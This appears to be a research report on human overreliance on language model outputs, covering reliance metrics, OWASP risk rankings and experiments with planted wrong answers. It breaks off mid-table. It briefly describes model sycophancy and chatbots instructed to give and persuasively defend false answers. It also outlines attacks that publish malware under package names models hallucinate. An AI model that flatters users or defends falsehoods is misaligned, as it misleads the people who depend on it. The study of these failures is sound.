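# Overreliance on language model outputs and the division of mitigation between application developers and model providers

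## What overreliance is, and who stands between the model and the user

Overreliance on a language model means accepting its output, acting on it, or handing the model a task when it is not reliable enough to justify doing so. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it writes just as fluently when the content is false. Most people use one through a product, such as a chat window on a company's website, a coding assistant, or a search tool. So when someone acts on a wrong answer, more than one company could usually have done something about it, and people disagree about which of them should.

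Suppose an airline runs a customer-service assistant on its website. A customer who has to cancel a trip asks whether she can get a refund. The assistant says she can if she cancels today and sends in a form within a month. She does both, but the airline rejects the form because her type of ticket is non-refundable. This example is fictional, but OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, a page of security guidance for developers, cites a successful lawsuit against Air Canada over wrong information from its chatbot.

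### Who controls what

The model provider is the company that trained the model and offers it to other businesses, for example through an API, a connection over which their software sends text and gets text back. The provider cannot keep up with this airline's refund rules, but it does shape what the model does when it lacks the answer. Training can make a model more or less prone to abstention (responding with "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer). It can also improve or damage calibration, the match between how confident the model's answers are and how often they are right. Training also affects sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which matters here because the customer was plainly hoping for a yes. If the model made up the refund rule, that rule is a hallucination, meaning false or unsupported output presented as fact.

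The application developer built the assistant on top of that model. The developer writes the instructions that accompany every customer's question, picks the data sources and designs the screen. Grounding, which means giving the model retrieved documents and requiring it to base its answer on them, would probably have helped here if the documents included the fare rules. The developer could also have checked the answer against the rule before the customer saw it, or put a link to the rule beside the answer. Cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept the model's answer, was another option, though an airline probably wouldn't want one on its refund page.

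The airline is the deploying organisation, meaning it puts the application to use. It decides whether the assistant handles refund questions or passes them to staff, and whether to honour a promise the assistant made. It also controls whether the fare rules stay current. The user decides whether to check the answer and what to do next. She has the least information of anyone involved, because she sees only a few lines of text and not the instructions, the documents or the assistant's record on questions like hers.

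One company can fill several of these roles. A provider that runs its own chat product is also that product's developer, and an airline with a software team may have built its own assistant.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make a similar division in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, where they sort the causes of overreliance into model, system and user factors. The model factors include human-like language, sycophancy and the way the model expresses certainty. The system factors include explanations, interface design and frictions, meaning steps that slow the user down. The user factors include cognitive capacity, experience and cognitive biases. They note that organisations can foster overreliance by treating AI systems as authoritative, but they don't give the deploying organisation its own category. It arguably deserves one, because an airline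 that closes its telephone line makes checking harder for every customer without changing the software.

Several parties could have prevented the mistaken cancellation, so each can blame another. OpenAI, a model provider, said in 2023 that mitigating overreliance depends on developers.

### Behaviour, and how it differs from trust

Researchers define overreliance as a behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two forms: adopting a system's output when it is wrong, and delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude or expectation towards the model, and a person can rely on a model without trusting it. The customer may have had a low opinion of chatbots and cancelled anyway because the telephone queue was an hour long. Ibrahim and colleagues include saving time and reducing workload among the motives, other than trust, that lead people to rely on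 a system. Someone else may trust the assistant completely and still look up the rule out of habit.

A survey of how much people trust a model is therefore weak evidence of how often they act on its mistakes. Guidance for developers does not always distinguish trust from behaviour. OWASP, for example, describes overreliance as users both placing "excessive trust" in a model's content and failing to verify it.

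If one looks only at single answers that are clearly right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The user follows the answer | The user does not follow the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The answer is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Hallucination concerns only the rows of this table. If the customer had suspected the answer was too generous, checked the fare rules and kept her ticket, the model would have produced the same false sentence, but she would not have overrelied on it. The harm occurs only if a person or another piece of software then takes the sentence as true and acts on it. SecureFlag's *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page from a security company, also places the core risk in this second step.

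A lower hallucination rate does not by itself determine how much overreliance there is. The number of wrong answers people accept is the number of wrong answers given multiplied by the acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that users adopt as their own. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 refund answers, 100 of them wrong, and customers accept 40% of the wrong ones. Then 40 customers act on a false rule. If the provider releases a better model that gives only 50 wrong answers, but customers notice the improvement, stop checking, and accept 80% of the errors, 40 customers still act on a false rule. These numbers are only an illustration, and experiments are needed to show whether people relax that much.

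Another difficulty with the table is that it classifies reliance by outcome. Suppose a lawyer pastes ten citations from a chatbot into a brief without opening any of them, and all ten happen to be real. Her reliance counts as appropriate under the table but not under the delegation half of the definition, since she gave the model a job it could easily have got wrong and had no means of catching a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues used a test of this second sort when they counted overreliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They looked for cases where humans had relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. Three language models labelled the 1,339 incidents and had to agree unanimously, and one of the researchers validated their ratings. The count covered AI systems of every kind. The number of overreliance incidents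 rose as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents over the decade to 2025.

The opposite problem also arises. A person who follows a source that is right 999 times in 1,000, on a matter of little importance, will eventually follow it into an error, and it seems harsh to call that a failure. Experimenters tend to avoid both problems by counting how often people accept answers that the experimenters know to be wrong. That measure is unambiguous, but it captures the outcome and is little evidence of whether the person's general habit was sensible.

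The word "overreliance" doesn't have to imply blame, either. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, definitions across disciplines agree that overreliance is typically unintentional, comes from a mismatch between the user's trust or expectations and the system, and produces measurable failures in judgement or oversight. The customer asked the airline's own assistant about the airline's rule, so if there was a failure of oversight in her case, it was mostly the airline's.

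One possible cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It probably had little to do with the refund, because the customer had no other evidence to override. It better fits cases where the user knows enough to object, such as Ibrahim and colleagues' example of a programmer who defers to the system and accepts generated code with a security hole, despite having the expertise to act differently. They also report that some researchers explain overreliance mainly by mental mechanisms such as automation bias, while others emphasise design, such as interfaces so frictionless that checking seems unnecessary. Those who favour the first explanation will tend to propose training users, and those who favour the second will want to redesign the interface.

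### Misuse and disuse

Both failures in the table were familiar well before language models. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people work with automation, published a typology that Ibrahim and colleagues take as a starting point. Overreliance corresponds to what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse of automation, and underreliance to disuse. "Misuse of AI" now usually means using it to hurt somebody, but in the 1997 sense a person misuses a machine by relying on it more than they should, without any bad intentions.

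Underreliance means not using output that was correct and would have helped. People do this when they overrate their own ability, when they have seen the machine make mistakes, when they cannot see how it works, or when they were already uncomfortable with automation. Researchers call this avoidance "algorithm aversion."

Considering overreliance and underreliance together helps in judging remedies. If an airline attached a stern warning to every answer its assistant gives, fewer customers would cancel tickets because of a false rule, but some others would doubt correct answers and fail to claim refunds they were owed. The warning would look like a success in a study that counted only the first group. General suspicion is not enough for appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and not following it when it is wrong.

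### Single errors and long-term dependence

People also use "overreliance" for a problem that develops over time. Following one incorrect AI diagnosis is a single error, but a doctor who consults the AI for years may gradually lose the ability to diagnose without it, even if every answer is right. Ibrahim and colleagues call this long-term pattern overdependence, the substitution of algorithmic processes for one's own judgement, learning and autonomy over an extended period. Its emotional form is an inappropriate attachment to a model as companion or confidant, which may displace relationships with people.

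Single errors and dependence can reinforce each other, since a person who has lost a skill is less able to notice when the model gets something wrong. Each can also occur alone. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing skills to language models is more serious than losing some mental arithmetic to calculators, which few people mind. They reason that a calculator is highly reliable and replaces a narrow skill, whereas language models are not yet reliably correct, and the abilities at risk include the critical thinking people use to evaluate information.

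This report is about users accepting individual wrong outputs. It does not cover loss of skill or emotional attachment, which require different evidence, gathered over years, and mostly different remedies.

### How security guidance has classified the problem

Developers have encountered overreliance largely through the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its list for language model applications has treated overreliance differently in each edition. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates the early versions to May and October 2023 and the 2025 edition to November 2024.

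The first list ranked overreliance ninth, as a separate risk. In OWASP's *LLM09*, overreliance arises when a model produces erroneous information "in an authoritative manner" and people or systems trust it without oversight or confirmation. In one of its scenarios, which became a standard example, a model suggests a code library that does not exist, and a programmer who trusts the suggestion installs a malicious package. The 2025 edition explains how an attacker arranges this. The attacker asks popular coding assistants for suggestions to learn which non-existent packages they tend to recommend, then publishes malware under those names.

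In its first list, OWASP placed the weakness in the application. It described an overall system "designed without proper checks and balances", so that false information reaches and misleads the user. It therefore advised developers to monitor outputs, compare several of the model's responses to one prompt, cross-check against trusted sources, communicate the model's limits, and build interfaces that encourage responsible use.

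The 2025 edition replaced Overreliance with Misinformation in ninth place and described overreliance as "a related issue" that makes the damage worse. The new heading moved the risk from what the user does to what the model produces, but the advice changed much less. OWASP still recommended validation, risk communication and careful interface design. It now listed retrieval of verified documents first, and added training for users and for the human reviewers who are supposed to catch errors. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence overreliance* still treats overreliance as a separate vulnerability.

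OWASP (2026) published the current edition in early August 2026 and moved Misinformation from ninth place to seventh, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported. Misinformation rose because the ranking now takes real incidents into account. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes, but this one gave votes 75% of the weight and incident data 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security firm, that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that its classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them to sort. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest such gap on the list according to Invicti's *OWASP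 LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

That is decent evidence that practitioners underrate the problem, but poor evidence of how common overreliance is. Public databases hold only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and counts are lower for the risks that defenders work hardest to prevent. Prompt injection, in which someone's input makes a model behave in ways the developer did not intend, tops the list but would have dropped off it if the ranking had used incidents alone. The Misinformation category also covers more than human error. Infosecurity Magazine paraphrases it as including false or unsupported output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or the action of an agent (a model that can operate other software).

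The project leaders therefore describe misinformation as a "system-level failure", as quoted by Help Net Security. For example, if the airline's assistant in the refund case could pay out refunds itself, an error about the fare rules could lead to a payment even if no customer believed it. The airline would then be overrelying on the model, in the delegation sense. SecureFlag recommends that before any such refund, the application check the authorisation and the facts of the booking against an authoritative source, whatever was said in the conversation.

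## How users decide whether to check an answer, and how overreliance is measured

The customer in the refund case could have looked up the fare rules before she cancelled. Whether that was worth her time depends on the chance p that the assistant's answer is wrong, the chance q that a check would catch the error, the loss L if she acts on a wrong answer, and the cost c of checking. If she acts without checking, she loses p × L on average. If she checks, she pays c every time and still loses L whenever the answer is wrong and the check misses it, which comes to c + p × (1 − q) × L. So checking pays when

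p × q × L > c

(This assumes that a caught error costs nothing more to put right.)

Say a check catches 80% of errors, acting on a wrong answer costs $50, and checking takes $2 worth of time. The average cost per answer is then:

| | Model wrong 10% of the time | Model wrong 2% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept without checking | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| Check first | $2.00 + $1.00 for missed errors = $3.00 | $2.00 + $0.20 for missed errors = $2.20 |

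Checking breaks even when the model is wrong 5% of the time. Suppose the provider reduces the model's error rate from 10% to 2%, and users sensibly stop checking. Checking caught four errors in five, so users miss errors in 2% of answers both before and after the improvement, at a cost of $1.00 per answer. Their total cost falls from $3.00 to $1.00 per answer because they no longer spend time checking. If the error rate had fallen only to 4%, users who stopped checking would miss twice as many errors as before but would still be better off.

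These users acted reasonably, even though their acceptance rate on wrong answers rises from 20% to 100%. Accepting a wrong answer can be rational, so it isn't enough to show overreliance. Measuring overreliance requires comparing the user's choice with a benchmark, such as what a person would have done if they knew how likely the answer was to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how much effort checking would take.

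*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) credits Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) with distinguishing between grading reliance by its outcome, as in the usual definition, and grading it by the user's strategy for deciding when to rely on the AI. Any strategy a real user could follow will sometimes lead to a wrong outcome.

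Few people do this arithmetic, but they seem to respond to the stakes. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) report that people overrely less when a correct answer matters to them, as with an email to their boss, than when little depends on it, as with judging the sentiment of a tweet.

Checking is also much harder for some people than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists intermittent connections, expensive mobile data, paywalled journals and a shortage of local reference sources as obstacles in poorer places. If checking is hard enough, it isn't worthwhile at any level of reliability. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models people reading AI-assisted research and shows that, above a certain level of difficulty, they choose only between trusting a result and ignoring it.

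### Misjudged odds and other people's losses

Users can apply the threshold only if they know p. A user who believes the model is wrong 2% of the time when it is actually wrong 10% of the time will skip the check and lose $5.00 per answer instead of $3.00. The opposite mistake costs less with these numbers. A user who believes the error rate is 10% when it is actually 2% will check needlessly and lose $2.20 per answer instead of $1.00.

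A user who knows a model's average error rate can still overrely on it for particular questions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a "blind" user, who decides whether to rely on a model without seeing how reliable it is on the task at hand. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of routine refund questions wrong and 30% of those involving unusual tickets, which make up one question in ten. The average error rate is 3.9%, which is below the break-even point, so a blind user who knows only the average never checks, overrelies on the assistant for the unusual tickets, and loses an average of $1.95 per answer. A user who could spot the unusual tickets would check only those and lose an average of $0.95.

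Users may skip checks that would reduce the total loss when other people bear most of the harm from a wrong answer. For example, suppose an airline employee uses the assistant to answer customers. A wrong answer costs $50 in total, but he bears only $10 of that, through an awkward conversation and some rework. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves him 80 cents on average and costs him $2 of effort, so he doesn't check. The average total loss is then $5.00 per answer, compared with $3.00 if he had checked, including his effort.

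*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) generalizes this. In its model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result, while the employer has its own gains and losses from the task. The condition for checking has the same form as the one above, except that the worker chooses the level of effort, and the value of catching an error depends on whether the worker can then do the task correctly and how much work redoing it takes. In the paper's illustrative example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. The paper shows that a worker can delegate far more than the employer would like without any bias or false belief, and that a more capable AI can make some workers' output worse from the employer's point of view.

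They also find that a small difference in the ability to catch errors can change behaviour abruptly. With the numbers used here and a model that is wrong 10% of the time, checking is worthwhile only for someone who catches more than 40% of errors. A person who catches 41% should check every answer, and so accepts 59% of wrong answers, while a person who catches 39% should check none, and so accepts all of them. This is a theoretical result, and real people surely behave less consistently, but it suggests that an average acceptance rate may hide a mixture of people who check everything and people who check nothing.

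A provider mostly changes p in the inequality, a developer can also lower c or raise q, and the deploying organisation often decides who bears L.

### Measuring reliance with two answers

Experimenters rarely know what a participant believes about p or how much effort checking takes them, so they mostly measure what people do with the advice. Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own ratings of their reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI.

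The standard set-up is the judge-advisor design, which researchers first developed to study advice between humans. The participant (the judge) answers a question alone, then sees advice, then gives a final answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this or a similar sequence. The first answer gives some idea of what the participant would have done without the advice.

Suppose the airline tests its assistant on trainees in the refund department, who answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a ticket is refundable. The results are invented:

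| Trainee's first answer | Assistant's answer | Questions | Final answer matches the assistant's | Final answer differs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The trainees alone answered 55 questions correctly, and the assistant answered 75 correctly. The common measures are calculated below, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives most of their formulas.

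| Measure | Formula | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers | 90/100 = 90% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the advice ÷ initial disagreements | 30/40 = 75% |
| Acceptance rate on wrong answers | wrong advice adopted ÷ all wrong advice | 21/25 = 84% |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice right | 24/30 = 80% |
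| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice wrong | 4/10 = 40% |
| Joint accuracy | right final answers ÷ all final answers | 73/100 = 73% |

Agreement is the crudest of these measures because it includes the 45 questions where the trainee already had the right answer and the assistant confirmed it. The switch fraction avoids this problem by including only the questions where they disagreed. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct, so neither can show overreliance. Raees and Papangelis criticize both measures for this reason, and each appears in eight of their 22 studies.

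For numerical questions, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a trainee first estimates a refund at $100, the assistant suggests $200, and she settles on $160, her weight of advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. Like the switch fraction, this measures only influence. If the correct refund was $110, her first estimate was more accurate than her final one.

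Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two measures that account for whether the advice was correct: relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A person who scores 100% on both always switches to correct advice after an initial mistake and always keeps a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

These measures leave out every case where the first answer and the advice agree. The trainees adopted 84% of the assistant's wrong answers, but their relative self-reliance of 40% means that they abandoned a right first answer for wrong advice in only 60% of the cases where they could have. The difference comes from the 15 questions where their first answer and the advice were both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues argue that in such cases one cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves, and that misleading someone who knew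 the answer is ethically different from failing to help someone who didn't.

That is reasonable for measuring how the AI affected people's judgement, but the 84% is more useful if the airline wants to know how many wrong answers will reach customers. The exclusion also leaves out some of the AI's influence, because a trainee who sees her mistake confirmed may drop a doubt she would otherwise have followed up.

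Reliance is easier to report as one number than as two, but a single number can hide a trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, meaning that people corrected more of their own mistakes. Explanations containing examples also lowered relative self-reliance by 1 to 25 percent compared with no explanation, meaning that people gave up more of their own right answers.

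Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from an older kind of text classifier, and the experimenters chose reviews so that half of it was wrong. Relative AI reliance was 39% when the screen also highlighted the words behind the advice and 30% when it didn't. Relative self-reliance was 69% with highlighting and 72% without. The researchers take this as evidence that people didn't simply follow more advice. The evidence is fairly thin, because the rise in AI reliance was only just significant and a study with about 100 people per group could easily miss a small fall in self-reliance.

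They use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, and their participants didn't reach that level. The invented trainees don't reach it either. They score 73% with the assistant, which is above their own 55% but below the 75% they would have scored by copying the assistant every time.

### Relying too much, or failing to tell right from wrong

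Results like the trainees' are common, and Guo and colleagues set out to resolve a contradiction they raise. A team that does worse than the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little. But researchers who examine the individual errors often trace most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which seems like relying on it too much.

One framework separates how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. Overreliance is a reliance level above that of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same information, weighs it perfectly and picks whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since a person can accept many wrong answers without overrelying in this sense.

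They compare four scores. R0 is the score from always following the better of the two, the person or the AI. R is the ideal decision-maker's score. Rm is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the real participant did, but may choose the best cases in which to do it. B is the participant's actual score. Then

reliance loss = (R − Rm) ÷ (R − R0)

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) ÷ (R − R0)

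For the trainees, R0 is 75, the score from always copying the assistant. If the ideal decision-maker could recognise every case, R would be 85, because she would follow the assistant in the 30 disagreements where it was right and ignore it in the other 10. She can't fix the 15 shared errors, since she may only choose between the two answers. She follows the assistant in 75% of disagreements, and so did the trainees, so Rm is also 85 and their reliance loss is zero. Their discrimination loss is (85 − 73) ÷ 10, or 1.2. They relied on the assistant exactly as often as they should have, but not always in the right cases. They lost 12 correct answers as a result, more than the 10 they could have gained by combining their knowledge with the assistant's.

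More cautious trainees might switch in only 10 disagreements, always correctly. They would get 65 questions right, with no discrimination loss and a reliance loss of 2.0. It would help them a great deal to learn that the assistant is usually right when it disagrees with them. The same information would not help the other trainees, and a warning to trust the assistant less might well lower their scores.

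Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal's team had speculated that explanations failed to help because they made people overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the lost performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. They suggest that explanations should help users recognise where the AI tends to fail, rather than try to adjust their overall trust.

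A more recent experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), shows why the separation matters. Explanations raised the measured rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. The gain therefore isn't evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

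Discrimination loss is hard to estimate because it depends on how much an ideal reasoner could have known. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound that assumes the outcome of each case can be known from the information on the screen, though a more conservative estimate supported the same conclusions. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, if some of an AI's errors follow no pattern, nobody can pick them out, and the best policy for those cases is to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is right more often. The scores also count right answers but not effort, so a person who skips a check because it isn't worth the effort will be scored as bad at discriminating.

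Another of their reanalyses suggests that the judge-advisor design affects the behaviour it is meant to measure. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than people who saw both together, although their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Few chatbot users write down their own answer first, so laboratory figures may overstate how well people decide how much to rely on AI in ordinary use.

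### Why these measures strain with language models

The refund customer asked because she didn't know, so she had no first answer, and relative self-reliance and the switch fraction are undefined for her. Ibrahim and colleagues describe further difficulties. In a conversation of many turns, an early suggestion can shape what the user asks later, so there is no single point at which the user receives advice and accepts or rejects it. The output may also be partly right, and a user may keep the argument but drop the conclusion, or the reverse.

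Often there is also no correct answer to compare with. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises this problem for personal and moral advice, where earlier research had found that even inconsistent AI advice could sway people's judgements. The few earlier experiments on language models that Ibrahim and colleagues cite avoided these problems by asking people to judge factual statements as true or false, a task that makes up a small part of what people use the models for.

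Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the output people adopt, rather than using a single accept-or-reject score. One way is to measure edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the user's draft into the final version. Another is to compare the meaning of the output and the final text, sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph. For conversations, they suggest tracking adoption from turn to turn. These methods measure reliance rather than overreliance, since a user who copies a correct paragraph word for word has done nothing wrong.

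They also want researchers to check how things turned out for the user, perhaps days or weeks later when the advice concerns a plan or a personal decision. Under this approach, users overrely when they rely on the model and don't achieve the outcome they wanted. They underrely when they don't rely on it and fail, but would have succeeded if they had.

This lets researchers study tasks with no answer key, but it brings back the problem of judging reliance by results. Suppose the customer uses a model to write a good appeal letter and the airline rejects it anyway. Under the definition, she is overreliant because she relied on the model and didn't get her refund, even if no letter could have worked. Comparing her result with what she would have achieved without the model would fix this, and the definition of underreliance already includes such a comparison.

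Their other suggestions seem easier to defend. They recommend recording whether users click on sources or ask follow-up questions, which would reveal cases like that of the lawyer who never opened her citations. They also recommend planting errors in controlled studies and plotting how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are correct.

### Detecting overreliance from what users do

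If overreliance shows in how users act, software could in principle detect it early enough to intervene. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for such signs among 77 participants using a chatbot built on GPT-4. Participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The experimenters had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information. They measured overreliance by how many of the planted errors remained in the summary or travel plan, and for the ranking by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

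A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut these records into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar sequences. Of 154 groups, 54 passed their tests of consistency, and 18 of those went with notably high or low overreliance. They describe five patterns:

- In trip planning, people who overrelied more copied and pasted five or six times a minute and left the text alone. People who overrelied less did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
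- People with low overreliance read the task carefully before they turned to the chatbot, both for the article and for the trip.
- In the ranking task, heavy reliers went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and then finished the ranking themselves.
- When summarising, heavy reliers scrolled quickly to obvious places on the page and moved large blocks of text. Others made small corrections to particular words.
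- Nine people who overrelied on the ranking task paused for a long time and then typed further questions to the chatbot.

The people who paused had apparently noticed that something was wrong. One asked about the lack of air on the moon. But they took their doubts to the chatbot, which had instructions to defend its false ranking with convincing reasons, and it persuaded them. Their check took effort but had almost no chance of catching the error. A chatbot in ordinary use may admit the error when challenged, so the study probably understates how well this kind of check usually works.

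Liu and colleagues found correlations but did not produce a working detector. They state that they had too little data to build a predictive model. They also gave each window of activity the participant's score for the whole task, so a careful minute in a careless session counted as careless. They acknowledge that participants might have copied quickly because of the 15-minute limit or low motivation. Someone who pastes without reading because the model is nearly always right and the stakes are low would produce the same clicks as someone who is overrelying.

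They nevertheless propose that interfaces treat these patterns as soft triggers, for instance by highlighting names and numbers when a user pastes repeatedly. Only a party that can see the behaviour can do this. The extension recorded activity on both the chat page and the page where participants did their work. A company that supplies only the model sees the messages that reach it, but not whether the user edits the answer after pasting it elsewhere. The developer of a writing tool or coding assistant can often see both the messages and the edits.

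## Experiments in which people are given wrong answers

Most researchers who measure how often people accept wrong answers insert the errors themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, inserted wrong answers to seven short puzzles on which people tend to make a particular mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

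In the first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and the other 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle and could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
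| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles on which people opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer, if they opened the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Right final answers, all puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 79.8% acceptance rate for wrong answers covers only the puzzles where people opened the chat. Across all the puzzles where the chatbot would have given a wrong answer, people opened the chat and adopted that answer about 42% of the time.

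The chatbot didn't cause all of that 42%. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the mistake people tend to make anyway. Some participants probably arrived at 10 cents by themselves and then saw the chatbot give the same answer. Shaw and Nave didn't collect a first answer, so their data can't separate these people from those who would have been right without the chatbot. Comparing the groups avoids this problem and shows that access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, nearly a third of the right answers people would otherwise have given.

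Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Those who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, where people use a tool but keep thinking. In their data, however, they tell the two apart by the result. When a person consulted a chatbot that was wrong, Shaw and Nave count following its answer as surrender (73.2% of such cases across all their experiments) and rejecting it and getting the puzzle right as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining cases, people rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Someone who worked carefully through the puzzle,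 made the usual mistake and then asked the chatbot for confirmation would count as having surrendered.

The label may still fit most of the cases, because it takes only a few seconds to see that a 10-cent ball means a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. But these participants earned nothing by checking, since only the third experiment paid people for right answers.

### Hurrying people, and rewarding them

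In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, about half the participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who opened the chat, people with and without the limit followed wrong answers about equally often (72.3% and 74.6% of the time), although Shaw and Nave had expected people in a hurry to rely on the chatbot more. The limit did make people worse at a puzzle that everyone attempted without the chatbot, which 32.6% of the hurried group got right, compared with 46.9% of the others.

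A pooled analysis of all the experiments gives a slightly different picture. When people with a time limit consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, they rejected the answer and solved the puzzle correctly 6.2% of the time, about 12 points less than people without a limit. They rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong 13.8% of the time, about 8 points more than people without a limit. So the time limit seems to have affected people's ability to find a better answer more than their willingness to reject the chatbot's.

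The third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, tested a way to make people more careful. Participants in one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They still accepted most of the wrong answers they got from a chatbot, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed right answers slightly more often, 92.2% of the time against 87.6%. This suggests that they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

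Some of the improvement had nothing to do with the chatbot, though. The same treatment raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on the puzzle without a chatbot, and from 30.7% to 45.5% on the puzzles with a wrong chatbot. A wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points when people had no reward or feedback, and by about 19 points when they had both. These differences are rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but they provide no evidence that the reward and feedback reduced the harm from a wrong chatbot.

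This experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered, because the same people received both.

### Payment without feedback

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested payment without feedback. They also let participants decline to answer and measured whether they did, which the puzzle experiments did not do. Across five experiments, 3,132 people faced the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

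They chose these questions so that the model would fail. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. (Several stronger models were often right, except on the hardest question.)

In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in the next experiment the researchers showed people some of its stored wrong answers instead. Among 310 new participants, the share who declined fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

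These two results are less alarming than they look, because participants lost nothing for a wrong answer. Copying the AI's answer gave them a chance of being right, which writing "I don't know" did not. The other three experiments are more informative because half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Paid? | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
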